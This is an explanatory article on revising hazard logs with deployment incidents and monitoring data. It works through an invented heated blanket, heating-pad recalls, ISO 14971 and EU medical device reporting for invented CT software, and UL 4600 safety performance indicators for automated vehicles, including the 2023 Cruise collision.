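# Updating hazard analyses with deployment incidents and monitoring data

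## What a hazard log records and why field evidence changes it

In a hazard analysis, safety engineers work out how a product could cause harm and what would prevent it. They do most of this work before the product enters use, so the analysis is largely a set of predictions. Updating it means correcting those predictions with evidence from the field, such as customer complaints, broken parts, unusual sensor readings and occasional injuries. Aviation, nuclear power, defence and medicine have established procedures for doing this, while developers of AI systems are still working theirs out.

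A hazard log is the controlled record of hazards, causes, risk estimates, controls and acceptance decisions. Medical device makers keep it in the risk management file required by ISO 14971, their international standard for risk management, and the US military calls it a hazard tracking system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) calls for the log to cover accidents that could happen as well as those that already have. When a project opens its log, then, nearly everything in it is a prediction. The Ministry tells projects to update the log when someone identifies a new hazard, when a relevant incident occurs, and when new information emerges about a recorded hazard.

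### One row, for a heated blanket

Suppose a company plans to sell a fleece blanket with a heating wire running through it and a controller on the cord. The example is invented, including every figure in the blanket's row of the hazard log.

A hazard is a condition or source that could lead to harm. Here it is a surface hot enough to burn the person touching it, and the harm is the burn. A cause is whatever brings the hazard about, such as a thermostat whose contacts stick closed, so the wire keeps heating. It helps to keep the three separate because they don't match up one to one. A stuck thermostat can both burn a sleeper and set fire to a mattress, and a surface can overheat for reasons unrelated to the thermostat.

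Severity is how bad the harm could be, probability is how likely it is, and risk is the combination of the two. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), which engineers cite as MIL-STD-882E, provides scales for severity and probability and a grid that combines them into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The company's engineers use this standard. A deep burn can disable someone permanently, so its severity is Critical. They expect several such burns across all the blankets sold, which counts as Occasional under the standard. Critical severity and Occasional probability together give a Serious risk.

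So the engineers add risk controls, meaning design features, safeguards, warnings or procedures that reduce a risk. The Department of Defense ranks these from most to least effective: choosing a design without the hazard, altering the design, adding engineered safeguards, adding warning devices, and relying on signs, procedures and training. The blanket gets a thermal fuse and a timer (engineered safeguards), a warning light, and a leaflet. The engineers also write a safety requirement, a testable statement of what the product must do or never do to keep the hazard controlled. With the controls in place, they judge such burns unlikely, though still to be expected among all the blankets sold. This probability level, called Remote, lowers the risk to Medium. A named person has to accept this remaining risk, called the residual risk.

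| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Surface hot enough to burn, in contact with a person |
| Cause | Thermostat contacts stick closed |
| Harm and severity | Deep burn, lasting disability: Critical |
| Risk before controls | Occasional, so Serious |
| Risk controls | Thermal fuse; three-hour timer; warning light; leaflet ("do not fold") |
| Safety requirement | With the thermostat stuck on, no point on the surface exceeds 45 °C |
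| Evidence | Bench test of 60 blankets, laid flat, thermostats jammed |
| Residual risk | Remote, so Medium; head of product safety accepts |

### What the row takes for granted

The engineers relied on several assumptions to fill in the table. They assumed that the user would be an adult who feels heat and moves away from it, that the blanket would lie flat, as it did on the test bench, and that somebody would be awake to see the warning light. They took the thermostat's failure rate from its supplier, say one in 100,000 over the life of a blanket (also an invented figure). A field report can contradict any of these assumptions and reveal one of five things: a new hazard, a new cause, a wrong estimate, a failed control or a changed context of use.

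Real heating products have supplied all five. *Hazards Associated with the Use of Electric Heating Pads* (1995) is a joint warning from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). At the time, the commission estimated that hospital emergency rooms treated more than 1,600 heating pad burns a year, about 45 percent of them in people over 65. The agencies listed two groups at particular risk, infants who may be unable to move away and people who may not feel a burn because of age, diabetes, spinal injury or medication. They added that long use on one spot can burn severely even at a low setting. These burns can happen without any part failing. If care homes start buying the invented blanket for their residents, it can meet its requirement and still burn people, because the context of use has changed and the probability in the row is for a different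 population.

The agencies also thought that careful inspection and proper use would have prevented most of these injuries. That may well be true, but it should concern anyone keeping a hazard log, because the main control was an instruction that a great many people did not follow.

Folding is a good example, since "never fold" was already on the agencies' list in 1995. In March 2026 the FDA gave its most serious recall class to a neck and shoulder heating pad from Navajo Manufacturing Company. According to the FDA's *Heating Pad Recall*, folding the pad concentrates the power in the folded area, the pad cannot detect the higher temperature there, and the automatic shut-off does not activate. Navajo had reported four serious injuries by 10 March. A row like the blanket's would need to add folding as a cause alongside the stuck thermostat and record the shut-off as a failed control.

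A control can also work as built and still fail to protect people. The FDA noted that users of the Navajo pad may notice a burning smell before it overheats, but someone asleep may not, and people do sleep under heated blankets. If a customer reports waking to a scorched sheet with the warning light on, the light worked but did not protect them. The Department of Defense asks programmes to check the two things separately, by verifying that a control is in place and validating that it is effective.

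Estimates are harder to judge. The CPSC's recall notices and safety warnings give the number of units and the number of reports. *Bedshe International Recalls Bedsure Electric Heating Blankets and Pads* (2023) lists 137 reports of fire, burning, melting or overheating for about 350,000 products, or one report per 2,600 products. *Heated Sherpa Throws and Blankets Recalled Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2026), about blankets from a seller called OCTROT, lists 555 reports for about 178,000 units, or one per 320. CPSC (2026) knew of five reports for about 700 Melinora blankets, or one per 140.

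These ratios can't rank the three products. OCTROT's blankets had been on sale for more than four years and Bedsure's for about four months, five reports is a tiny number, and units sold are a poor measure of exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. The ratios can still refute an estimate. Many owners throw a smelly blanket away without reporting it, so the true failure rate is probably higher than the reported one. If the invented supplier promised one failure in 100,000 and one owner in 2,600 complains of overheating, the promise is wrong, provided the complaints are genuine and concern that thermostat. A low count of complaints doesn't confirm an estimate, because it may only mean that owners didn't report failures. An estimate can be too high or too low, and in either case the Department of Defense requires the responsible authority to accept the revised risk.

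The three products also show that one hazard can have several causes. Bedsure's controllers malfunctioned, OCTROT's cords detached and ignited, and Melinora's heating wires melted through the fabric. OCTROT's detached cords can also give an electric shock. This is a new hazard that needs its own row, because the source of harm is electric current instead of heat and the thermal fuse may not protect against it.

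### Which events count

An incident is an event in testing or use that caused harm or a breach of intended behaviour. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both. For example, an electric blanket that melts on an empty bed has breached its intended behaviour and could have burned someone. A precursor is an event or condition that completes part of the path to a major accident. If the factory fits a batch of blankets with thermal fuses of the wrong rating, nothing has overheated yet, but the blankets have lost one of the barriers between a stuck thermostat and a house fire.

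A log that recorded only injuries would miss most of this evidence. Of the 555 OCTROT reports, at least 513 involved neither a fire nor an injury. The FDA's *Whele LLC Recalls Mighty Bliss Electric Heating Pads* lists 286 complaints over about fourteen months and 31 reported injuries, all before the recall notice went out in October 2022. It is unclear how many of those injuries an earlier review of the complaints that involved no injury would have prevented. But those complaints contained information about the same defects, and a manufacturer can act on such complaints before anyone is hurt.

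How the maker responds to a report matters as much as receiving it. Sending the customer a new blanket of the same design settles one case but leaves every other blanket and the inaccurate row in the hazard log unchanged. A company can therefore handle returns well for years without updating its hazard analysis. Feedback into the analysis begins when someone asks which entry in the row the event contradicts, and then changes the entry, the design or both.

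### The loop

The work of turning a report into a changed row falls into seven steps. Suppose that customers begin burning themselves on folded blankets.

1. Collect. The company gathers complaints, returned blankets and monitoring data, including reports that mention no injury.
2. Recognise. Someone reads "smelled odd, sent it back" and sees a possible overheating event in it.
3. Investigate. Engineers examine the returned blanket, ask how the customer used it, and fold a new one the same way to see whether it overheats.
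4. Attribute. They establish which part, or which combination of parts, produced the event. Here the fold supplied the heat and the fuse sat too far away to feel it; either alone would have been harmless.
5. Re-estimate. They set the number of events against the exposure and find that such burns are Occasional after all, which returns the risk to Serious.
6. Revise. They add folding to the causes, record that the fuse does not protect a fold, and rewrite the requirement so that it holds for a folded blanket. The head of product safety must decide again whether to accept what remains.
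7. Verify. They test the new design folded, then watch the field reports to see whether the burns stop. If they don't, the company goes back to collecting and investigating.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* treats it as inevitable that projects will derive new requirements as a system evolves, so new requirements at the sixth step are not a sign that the original analysts were careless.

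The loop can break at any step, and it breaks easily when different organisations handle different parts of it. With the Melinora blankets, the CPSC had the reports and had recognised the defect, but the manufacturer, Leevana, had the design and did not respond to the commission's requests for a recall or for information. The commission could only tell people to throw the blankets away.

### Why machine-learning systems strain the loop

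An engineer can check a failed thermostat against its specified trip temperature. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training data. Its developers choose the data and the training method, but they do not specify what it will do with each input, and when it misbehaves there may be no faulty part to find.

Even for ordinary software, the Department of Defense holds in its standard that the probability of failure of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data", because software is specific to its application and does not have failure rates as hardware does. In the same standard, it insists that field data can raise or lower a risk. The two positions are compatible if one counts accidents to the whole system in its actual use and does not carry over a component's record from some other use. This leaves a narrower base of evidence for machine learning than blanket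 makers have.

Use is also open-ended. A blanket has one purpose and a fairly short list of misuses, but people ask a language model, a system that learns from text and produces text, about medicine, law, chemistry and their marriages, so there is no natural limit to the assumptions about who will use it and in what conditions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers should identify for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They also expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly there. They still want developers to use hazard logs, and they object to safety arguments that concentrate on the moment of release, because in their field evaluation continues until a system leaves service.

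A deployed AI model changes more often than a physical product such as a blanket. Its provider may replace it several times a year, and the company that deploys it may rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. Each change creates a new configuration, the exact combination of model version, serving software, prompts, tools and settings in use at a given time. Six months without an incident is evidence about the old configuration, and someone has to argue that it carries over to the new one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, considered this enough of a problem to include a separate template for changes over time in their set of safety argument templates for autonomous systems with machine-learning parts. They also ask assessors to record their doubts explicitly as "defeaters", for example, that the analysis has left certain hazards untreated.

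## Setting up the collection and review of field information: medical devices

The law requires makers of medical devices, which range from bandages to pacemakers and diagnostic software, to update their risk files with field evidence. Clause 10 of ISO 14971, whose third edition appeared in 2019, sets out the procedure. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, the European Union has harmonised this edition with its device law, so a company can use the standard to show that it meets the law. The FDA has also recognised this edition.

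An invented example is software that reads CT scans of the head. When it detects signs of bleeding, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue. If it misses a bleed, the scan keeps its ordinary place and the patient may wait hours for treatment. In its risk file, the company predicts that the software will miss 8 in every 100 bleeds and sets the acceptable limit at 10 in 100. All figures for this software are also invented.

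### Clause 10 of ISO 14971

*Production, post-production and the new ISO 14971*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, divides the manufacturer's work under clause 10 of the standard into setting up a system, collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it.

The manufacturer describes the system in its risk management plan, including its methods for processing data, such as statistical tests for trends. These decisions limit what the company can learn later. A hospital that buys the CT software won't normally send the maker its radiologists' final reports, and without them the maker can't count the bleeds the software missed. The maker does best to arrange access to these reports before installing the software. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers to manufacturers' questions, also advises reviewing the file at fixed intervals and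 having a way to call extra reviews, for example when adverse events become more frequent.

During collection, the manufacturer has to actively look for information. Besides complaints, BSI lists suppliers, new standards, alternative treatments and public information about similar products. Those products need not be medical, since a company that makes a heated medical device could learn from a recall of heated blankets. In a 2023 talk covered in *MedCon*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the FDA investigator Thomas Peter added installation and servicing records, scientific literature and social media posts. He told manufacturers that "nothing can substitute for actually putting the device in the hands of users."

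Software makers also have to watch the bug lists of the components they bought or downloaded. The Johner Institute recommends a table that gives each component's version, maker, safety classification and a link to its bug list. The company has to classify a component separately for each device, because a bug that is harmless in one product may be dangerous in another. The institute cites Roche as a good example, after the German regulator published a report of a safety problem caused by a faulty Oracle component.

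At the review, the manufacturer decides whether the information matters for safety. It asks:

- Does a hazard or hazardous situation exist that the file does not contain?
- Is an estimated risk no longer acceptable?
- Do the benefits still outweigh the overall residual risk?
- Has the generally acknowledged state of the art changed?

The answer to the last question can make a risk unacceptable even when the device has not changed. The state of the art is what people in the field currently accept as good practice, which is not necessarily the most advanced technology. If rival CT software comes to miss only 3 bleeds in 100, a product that still misses 8 may no longer meet the state of the art, even though its performance matches the prediction in its file. BSI expects manufacturers to update their criteria for acceptable risk when this happens, and it does not accept cost as a reason for leaving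 an unnecessary risk in place.

If any answer is unfavourable, the manufacturer must review the risk file, assess new risks, reassess old ones, and decide whether to add risk controls. It may also have to act on devices already in use. The Johner Institute lists withdrawing the device, improving it, narrowing its intended purpose, giving better information and training customers. The manufacturer must also consider what the finding implies for its earlier risk management work. If engineers missed a hazard because nobody interviewed night staff, they may have missed others for the same reason, and correcting one row of the hazard analysis won't reveal them.

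### What European law adds

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) makes most of this law and adds reports and deadlines. Under Article 83, the manufacturer must run a post-market surveillance system, which means actively collecting and reviewing data on a product already in use, according to a plan. The effort should be proportionate to the device's risk class (I, IIa, IIb or III, from lowest to highest). The manufacturer must use the data to update its risk management, design information, instructions and clinical evaluation.

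Article 84 requires a surveillance plan, which must cover post-market clinical follow-up or justify leaving it out. In this follow-up, the manufacturer actively collects clinical data instead of relying on what users send in. For the CT software, this could be a study comparing its flags with radiologists' final reports at ten hospitals.

The results go into a periodic safety update report. As adopted in 2017, the Regulation requires manufacturers to update this report at least yearly for class IIb and III devices and at least every two years for class IIa. Manufacturers of class I devices write a simpler report and update it when necessary. The periodic report must give the conclusions on benefit and risk, the main findings of the clinical follow-up, the volume of sales, an estimate of the size and characteristics of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often they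 use it. These last items describe exposure, which recall notices for heated blankets leave out.

A manufacturer has to report a serious incident to the national authority without waiting for a periodic report. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. The report is due as soon as the manufacturer establishes that its device caused the incident, or that this is reasonably possible, and always within a fixed time limit.

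| Event | Latest report, counted from the day the manufacturer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days |
| Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway, and may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. An early report is therefore weak evidence that the device was at fault.

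Article 88 covers trend reporting for less serious events. The manufacturer has to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. It measures the increase against the frequency it predicted in its own documents. False alarms from the CT software, for example, matter because they push other urgent scans down the queue. If the manufacturer predicted one complaint about false alarms per 10,000 scans, it would expect 20 complaints over six months in which hospitals run 200,000 scans. If hospitals complain 45 times, the manufacturer probably has a trend to report.

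This rule only works if the manufacturer has set an expected complaint rate before release. The manufacturer also chooses the statistical method and the observation period, and records both in the surveillance plan. These commitments make it harder to explain away an increase later. But a manufacturer that set the expected rate too high would seldom have a trend to report, so reviewers need to examine this baseline as well as the complaints.

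The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published its first dedicated guidance on post-market surveillance on 19 December 2025. *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the group expects manufacturers to start the surveillance plan during development and to keep collecting data until the last device sold reaches the end of its intended lifetime. *MDCG 2025-10* (OpenRegulatory, 2026), a consultancy's summary of the guidance, recommends tying every indicator in the plan to a hazard or a criterion for acceptable risk, so that everyone knows what happens when an indicator crosses its threshold. The guidance is not binding, though auditors will probably use it as a checklist.

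The group and Thomas Peter differ somewhat in emphasis on the use of social media. The group warns that unverifiable posts can lead a company to overreact. *What this new guidance means for your MDR/IVDR system*, from the certification company DQS, offers a reasonable compromise in which the company keeps reading such channels but documents how it checks posts and keeps them from distorting the trend figures.

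European authorities are supposed to share all these reports through a database called Eudamed, which the European Commission is supposed to search for patterns that no single country would see. The module for incidents and periodic reports isn't running yet, so manufacturers report through national channels. Four other modules became mandatory on 28 May 2026 (BASG, the Austrian regulator, *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED*, 2025), but they cover matters such as registering companies and devices. A Commission timeline cited by BIVDA, the British association for makers of laboratory tests, gives the second quarter of 2027 for mandatory use of the incident module. A module becomes mandatory six months after the Commission declares it functional, so meeting that date requires a declaration by the end of 2026.

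These deadlines may change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the limit for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days. It also proposed requiring periodic reports for class IIb and III devices only every two years after the first year. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the proposal then went before Parliament and Council. The Regulation already has a consolidated version dated 19 July 2026, and manufacturers should take their deadlines from the latest version.

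### The American rules

In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same limit applies to a malfunction that hurt no one but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, so manufacturers must report many near misses. The limit is five working days when the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals also have reporting duties, while patients and individual clinicians may report voluntarily.

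The FDA stores these reports in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, which anyone can search. An engineer planning a new device can use it to read how competing products have failed. MAUDE alone can't give a failure rate because it doesn't record how widely each device is used. Europe's periodic safety update reports supply part of that information, but most American devices have no equivalent report.

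The FDA's quality rule requires companies to learn from complaints internally. Since 2 February 2026 it has incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for devices. According to the Johner Institute, ISO 13485 requires documented procedures for collecting, recording and analysing data such as customer feedback. The FDA has not made ISO 14971 compulsory in the same way, but its investigators examine risk files and expect companies to keep them current.

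### One complaint, from receipt to the risk file

A hospital writes to the maker of its CT software: "Your program did not flag a bleed on Saturday night. The patient got worse before we read the scan."

The complaint handler records the date of receipt, because the reporting deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of the event. She also records the software version and the scanner's settings, and asks for a copy of the scan without the patient's name.

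The safety officer then decides whether to report. The delay may have contributed to a serious deterioration, so the incident is reportable in Europe even though nobody knows yet whether the software was at fault. Because the risk file anticipated missed bleeds, one could argue for the 15-day limit, but he follows the 10-day limit to be safe. If the hospital were American, he would have 30 days. He also tells the engineers to preserve the software version and its logs, because European manufacturers must inform the authorities before altering a device in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

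When the engineers rerun the scan, the software misses the bleed again. The images show 5-millimetre slices of the head, but the company had tested its software on slices of 2.5 millimetres or less. In January, the hospital had started using thicker slices at night.

A single miss doesn't contradict an estimate of 8 in 100, so the company asks the hospital to compare its radiologists' reports with the software's flags for every thick-slice scan since January. The radiologists found 60 bleeds, and the software missed 15 of them. At the rate given in the file, it would have missed about 5. If that rate were correct for these scans, the probability of 15 or more misses would be less than 1 in 10,000.

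At the review, the team finds no new hazard, since missed bleeds are already in the file, but it finds a new cause. The risk is no longer acceptable for thick slices, because 25 misses in 100 is well above the company's limit of 10. The team also learns that two rival products do not analyse thick slices, so the state of the art has changed.

The company warns every hospital using the software in a field safety notice, which European law requires it to write "without understating the level of risk". It then releases an update that declines thick-slice scans and marks them "not analysed" in the queue. It must report such a corrective action to the authorities before carrying it out, unless the matter is too urgent. In the risk file, the engineers add slice thickness as a cause, revise the estimate and record the new control with its test results. They also add a row for the risk, created by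 the new control, that a radiologist overlooks the "not analysed" mark. Finally, they add slice thickness to the installation checklist.

If the investigation had instead found thin slices, a very small bleed, 5 misses out of 60 at the hospital, and rival products that did no better, the company could have left the file's estimate unchanged, provided it recorded why. DQS suggests keeping a simple trace from each signal to the document it changed. The company can also use such a trace to record a decision to change nothing.

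| Step | File changes (invented) | File stays the same (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Missed bleed, patient deteriorated | Missed bleed, patient deteriorated |
| Assessment | Thick slices; 15 misses in 60 bleeds | Thin slices; 5 misses in 60 bleeds |
| Decision | Corrective action and field safety notice | No action; estimate still holds and rivals do no better |
| Record | New cause, revised estimate, new control | Dated reason, name of the person who decided, event added to trend data |

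If the company writes "known limitation" in the right-hand column, it still has to check that the limitation occurs no more often than predicted. It also has to send the authority an incident report in both cases, because the duty to report depends on what may have happened to the patient, not on whether the company thinks its risk file was correct.

### How the procedure works in practice

Inspectors often find that manufacturers don't keep their risk files up to date. In the talk that RAPS covered, Thomas Peter described manufacturers who wrote a risk file during development and never updated it. Others had recurring complaints in their quality data about a risk that their file did not address, or their devices failed more often than estimated in the file. Some had no procedure for updating the file, and others did not follow the one they had.

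Peter also objected to companies that decide on corrective action by frequency alone. If the CT software's maker investigated only after five complaints in a quarter, it could leave four deaths uninvestigated but would have to investigate five complaints about the colour of a button. He wanted companies to base their threshold on the risk file, which already records how severe each harm is.

Peter gave no counts, so his talk shows what goes wrong but not how often. Others in the field have had similar experiences. The Johner Institute, which sells help with this problem, calls the period after release one of the most common sources of deviations in audits. It also says that auditors often begin by checking when the company last changed the file. This check is crude but sensible. After thousands of people have used a device for three years, its maker has almost certainly learned something,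 and a file last changed on the day of release contains none of it.

The figures on reports that reach the FDA are better. UA.News' *In the US, 55% of summary medical device reports were filed late* describes a study in *The BMJ* of summary reports, in which a manufacturer covers many similar events in one submission. The researchers examined all 6,308 summary reports that reached MAUDE between July 2019 and June 2025. These covered 159,503 adverse events, about 25 per report, and most concerned high-risk devices. Manufacturers filed 55 percent of the reports after the 30-day deadline and named no problem with the device or its use in 57 percent.

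The missing descriptions may do more damage than the delay, because Clause 10 directs manufacturers to learn from similar products, and an engineer who searches MAUDE for the ways a rival's device fails will learn little from a report that doesn't identify the failure. Event counts are also unreliable. About 7 percent of the summary reports gave the number of events as one, and manufacturers had wrongly marked 11 percent as ordinary reports, so anyone who counts reports instead of events can greatly underestimate a problem.

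In 2019, the FDA ended an earlier programme that had let manufacturers submit millions of notifications in summary form. It feared that the format could hide warning signs, but similar exemptions remain in use. The FDA is now moving to a new system, AEMS, meant to combine its existing reporting systems and publish reports in real time. Faster publication should help other manufacturers, but it can't supply details that the reporting company left out.

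These figures do not measure under-reporting, because a database contains only the events that people report. Estimating how many are missing requires comparing the reports with an independent count, such as a patient registry or a clinical follow-up study. In the CT example, the manufacturer received one complaint, while the comparison with radiologists' reports revealed 15 misses. The ratio of reported to actual events will differ between devices, and a manufacturer that collects only complaints cannot know its own. The European legislators evidently expected users to under-report, because they told member states to run information campaigns encouraging patients and clinicians to report.

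### Devices that contain machine learning

Reporting systems suit devices that fail in visible, separate events, such as a pump that stops or a wire that breaks. A MAUDE report describes one such event, giving the device, the date, the type of problem and what happened to the patient. Some failures of machine-learning devices are hard to report this way. The serious fault in the CT software was a miss rate three times the predicted one at certain scanner settings, and a single event could not have shown this.

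Radiologists also know that the software overlooks some bleeds, so they have little reason to call another miss a malfunction. Often nobody will notice a miss, because the radiologist reads the scan in time or fails to see the bleed too. If the software works worse for elderly patients, that appears only when someone breaks down the results by age. A radiologist may also read a scan less carefully because the software did not flag it, and a missed diagnosis that results partly from this fits poorly under either "device problem" or "user error". As with the heated blankets, a low number of reports doesn't show that failures are rare.

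A better approach is to measure performance continuously, though regulators are still working out how. In September 2025 the FDA requested public comments on measuring the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including which measures work, where the data should come from and what should trigger a response when performance declines. Measurement is also difficult in practice because somebody must establish the right answer for each case. Hospitals have radiologists' final reports for CT scans, but checking a device that predicts heart attacks within five years would take five years of follow-up. In Europe, makers of medical AI must also satisfy the monitoring rules of the EU AI Act, and LexisNexis' *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) introduces official guidance on combining these with their duties under medical device law.

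When measurement reveals a problem, the manufacturer may want to retrain the model, but in the United States a significant change to a device normally requires a new FDA review. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one and what results an update must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that stay within it without a new submission.

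For the CT software, such a plan might cover retraining on images from new scanners, with a rule that no update may miss more bleeds than the version before it. It would not cover extending the software to newborns if the FDA had authorised it only for adults. The maker still has to check the plan's risk assessment against field data. Each update creates a new configuration, so the maker needs to record the software version with every complaint and performance measurement. Otherwise it could combine results from before and after the retraining and miss a decline in the new version's performance.

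## Choosing indicators that test safety claims: automated driving

The European rule on trend reporting works only if a device maker has predicted a complaint rate before release. Developers of driverless cars extend this practice to their whole safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. They attach measurements to its individual claims, so they know which claim to doubt when a result is bad.

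The method comes from UL 4600, an American safety standard for products that operate without human supervision. The current text dates from March 2023 and covers driverless trucks as well as cars (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

### What counts as a safety performance indicator

Under UL 4600, a safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who helped write the standard, insists on all three parts. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), he and Aaron Kane give the example of a camera that misses 1 percent of the objects in front of it. This figure alone doesn't show whether the car is safe, because that depends on what the other sensors catch. It becomes an indicator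 once engineers work out how high the miss rate can be before a particular claim fails, and compare the measured rate with that limit.

Other measurements are general performance metrics. A smooth ride through corners matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. A company can make crashes per mile an indicator by pairing it with a limit and a claim such as "causes fewer injuries than human drivers", but it is still a poor guide to what needs fixing. A rise in crashes doesn't show which part of the safety argument failed, and a good average can hide a specific fault. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that deciding how safe is safe enough takes far more than a comparison with human drivers.

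Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as collisions. Leading indicators measure conditions that tend to come before them, such as a sensor failing to detect pedestrians. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that UL 4600 does not accept a safety case that relies on lagging indicators alone. The standard also strongly recommends comparing predictions based on leading indicators with later data from lagging ones, and recalibrating the leading indicators.

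### An invented example: stopping for school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Suppose a company claims that its driverless cars fail to stop, or to stay stopped, at most once in 10,000 encounters with such buses. The company supports this claim with several smaller ones and assigns an indicator to each. All the figures are invented.

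| Claim | Metric and threshold (invented) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops and stays stopped | At most 1 failure per 10,000 encounters | Lagging |
| The cameras recognise the flashing lights in time | At most 1 late recognition per 1,000 encounters, from recorded footage | Leading |
| Remote staff answer the car's questions about buses correctly | At most 1 wrong answer per 1,000 questions | Leading |

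During a school term, the fleet meets 50,000 stopped buses and the company counts 12 failures. If the cars failed exactly once in 10,000 encounters, as claimed, the company should expect 5 failures, and the probability of 12 or more would be about 0.5 percent. That probability would be even lower if the true failure rate were lower than claimed. The calculation assumes that failures occur independently. The section on airworthiness covers the statistics of rare events.

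A single failure shows very little about whether automated cars meet a safety target. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. If one car has an incident, only the whole fleet's record can show whether it is the one the budget allows.

They also consider a claim false once its indicator crosses the threshold. In industry slides on safety cases, Noah Carlson calls such a claim "potentially invalid". For a claim about a rate, Carlson's wording is more accurate, since 12 failures could still be bad luck. But the company shouldn't wait for certainty, because its cars are driving past children in the meantime.

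It has to reopen several things:

- **The acceptance decision.** Someone accepted the residual risk on the basis of 1 failure in 10,000. That person must now decide whether the cars can keep driving near buses during the investigation.
- **The evidence.** The company may have relied on simulated buses in good light, while real ones often load at dawn.
- **The configuration.** Suppose 10 of the 12 failures followed a software release that covered only 15,000 of the encounters. That is nearly 7 failures per 10,000, while the older version stayed within the claim. UL 4600 requires companies to link indicator data to the configuration that produced it, which makes this comparison possible.
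- **The smaller claims.** If neither leading indicator moved, the cars are failing in a way that the company does not measure.
- **Other claims that use the same evidence.** If the cameras are slow to recognise flashing lights on a bus, the claim about ambulances needs checking too.

The response can go beyond software changes. Ratiu and colleagues list lowering speeds, closing areas to the cars and, in the extreme case, grounding the fleet. The company would also correct the safety case and, if the investigation finds a cause that it had not been measuring, add an indicator for it.

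### Duties to monitor and report

UL 4600 is one of several sources of monitoring duties. Another is ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, which covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design is not good enough, for example when low sun blinds a camera. These hazards resemble the heating pad burns that occur without any part failing. The standard requires the manufacturer to set up field monitoring before release and run it while the vehicles are in use. The manufacturer has to look for hazardous scenarios that its analysis missed, foreseeable misuse, and changes in traffic or surroundings that undermine its earlier assumptions. It then has to assess the risk and act if it is no longer acceptable.

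UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, makes similar duties binding for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents, correct the gaps they find and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. The UN's forum on vehicle regulations then drafted broader rules for automated driving systems, to be voted on in June 2026. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and in-service monitoring and reporting.

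The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. As amended in June 2025, the order gives companies five days to report a crash involving a driverless car if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. Companies must report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Earlier versions allowed one day for the most serious crashes.

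The order covers only crashes, so operators do not have to report near misses, such as a car driving past a loading school bus without hitting anything. American medical device makers, by contrast, must report many near misses.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

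According to the recall report that Cruise filed in November 2023, the car pulled over because its software had misclassified the collision as an impact on the car's side. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired to examine the crash, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but never identified them as a person.

Pulling over after a crash is normally a sensible risk control, because another driver may run into a car that stops in its lane. Here the maneuver itself became a hazard. It relied on the assumption that the software had correctly identified and located the person or object the car had hit. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after similar collisions.

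Crashes per mile would not have revealed this weakness, because the statistic would have counted one collision, started by another driver, and left out the dragging. Cruise could have found the weakness with a leading indicator, such as how often its software correctly identified the point of impact in minor scrapes and in tests with dummies, which produce far more data than collisions with pedestrians.

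The collision also showed how much regulators depend on complete reports. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The following year, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its early crash reports had omitted the dragging. A safety engineer relying on those reports would not have known about the post-crash manoeuvre, the part of the event that most needed analysis.

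### Waymo and the school buses, 2025 to 2026

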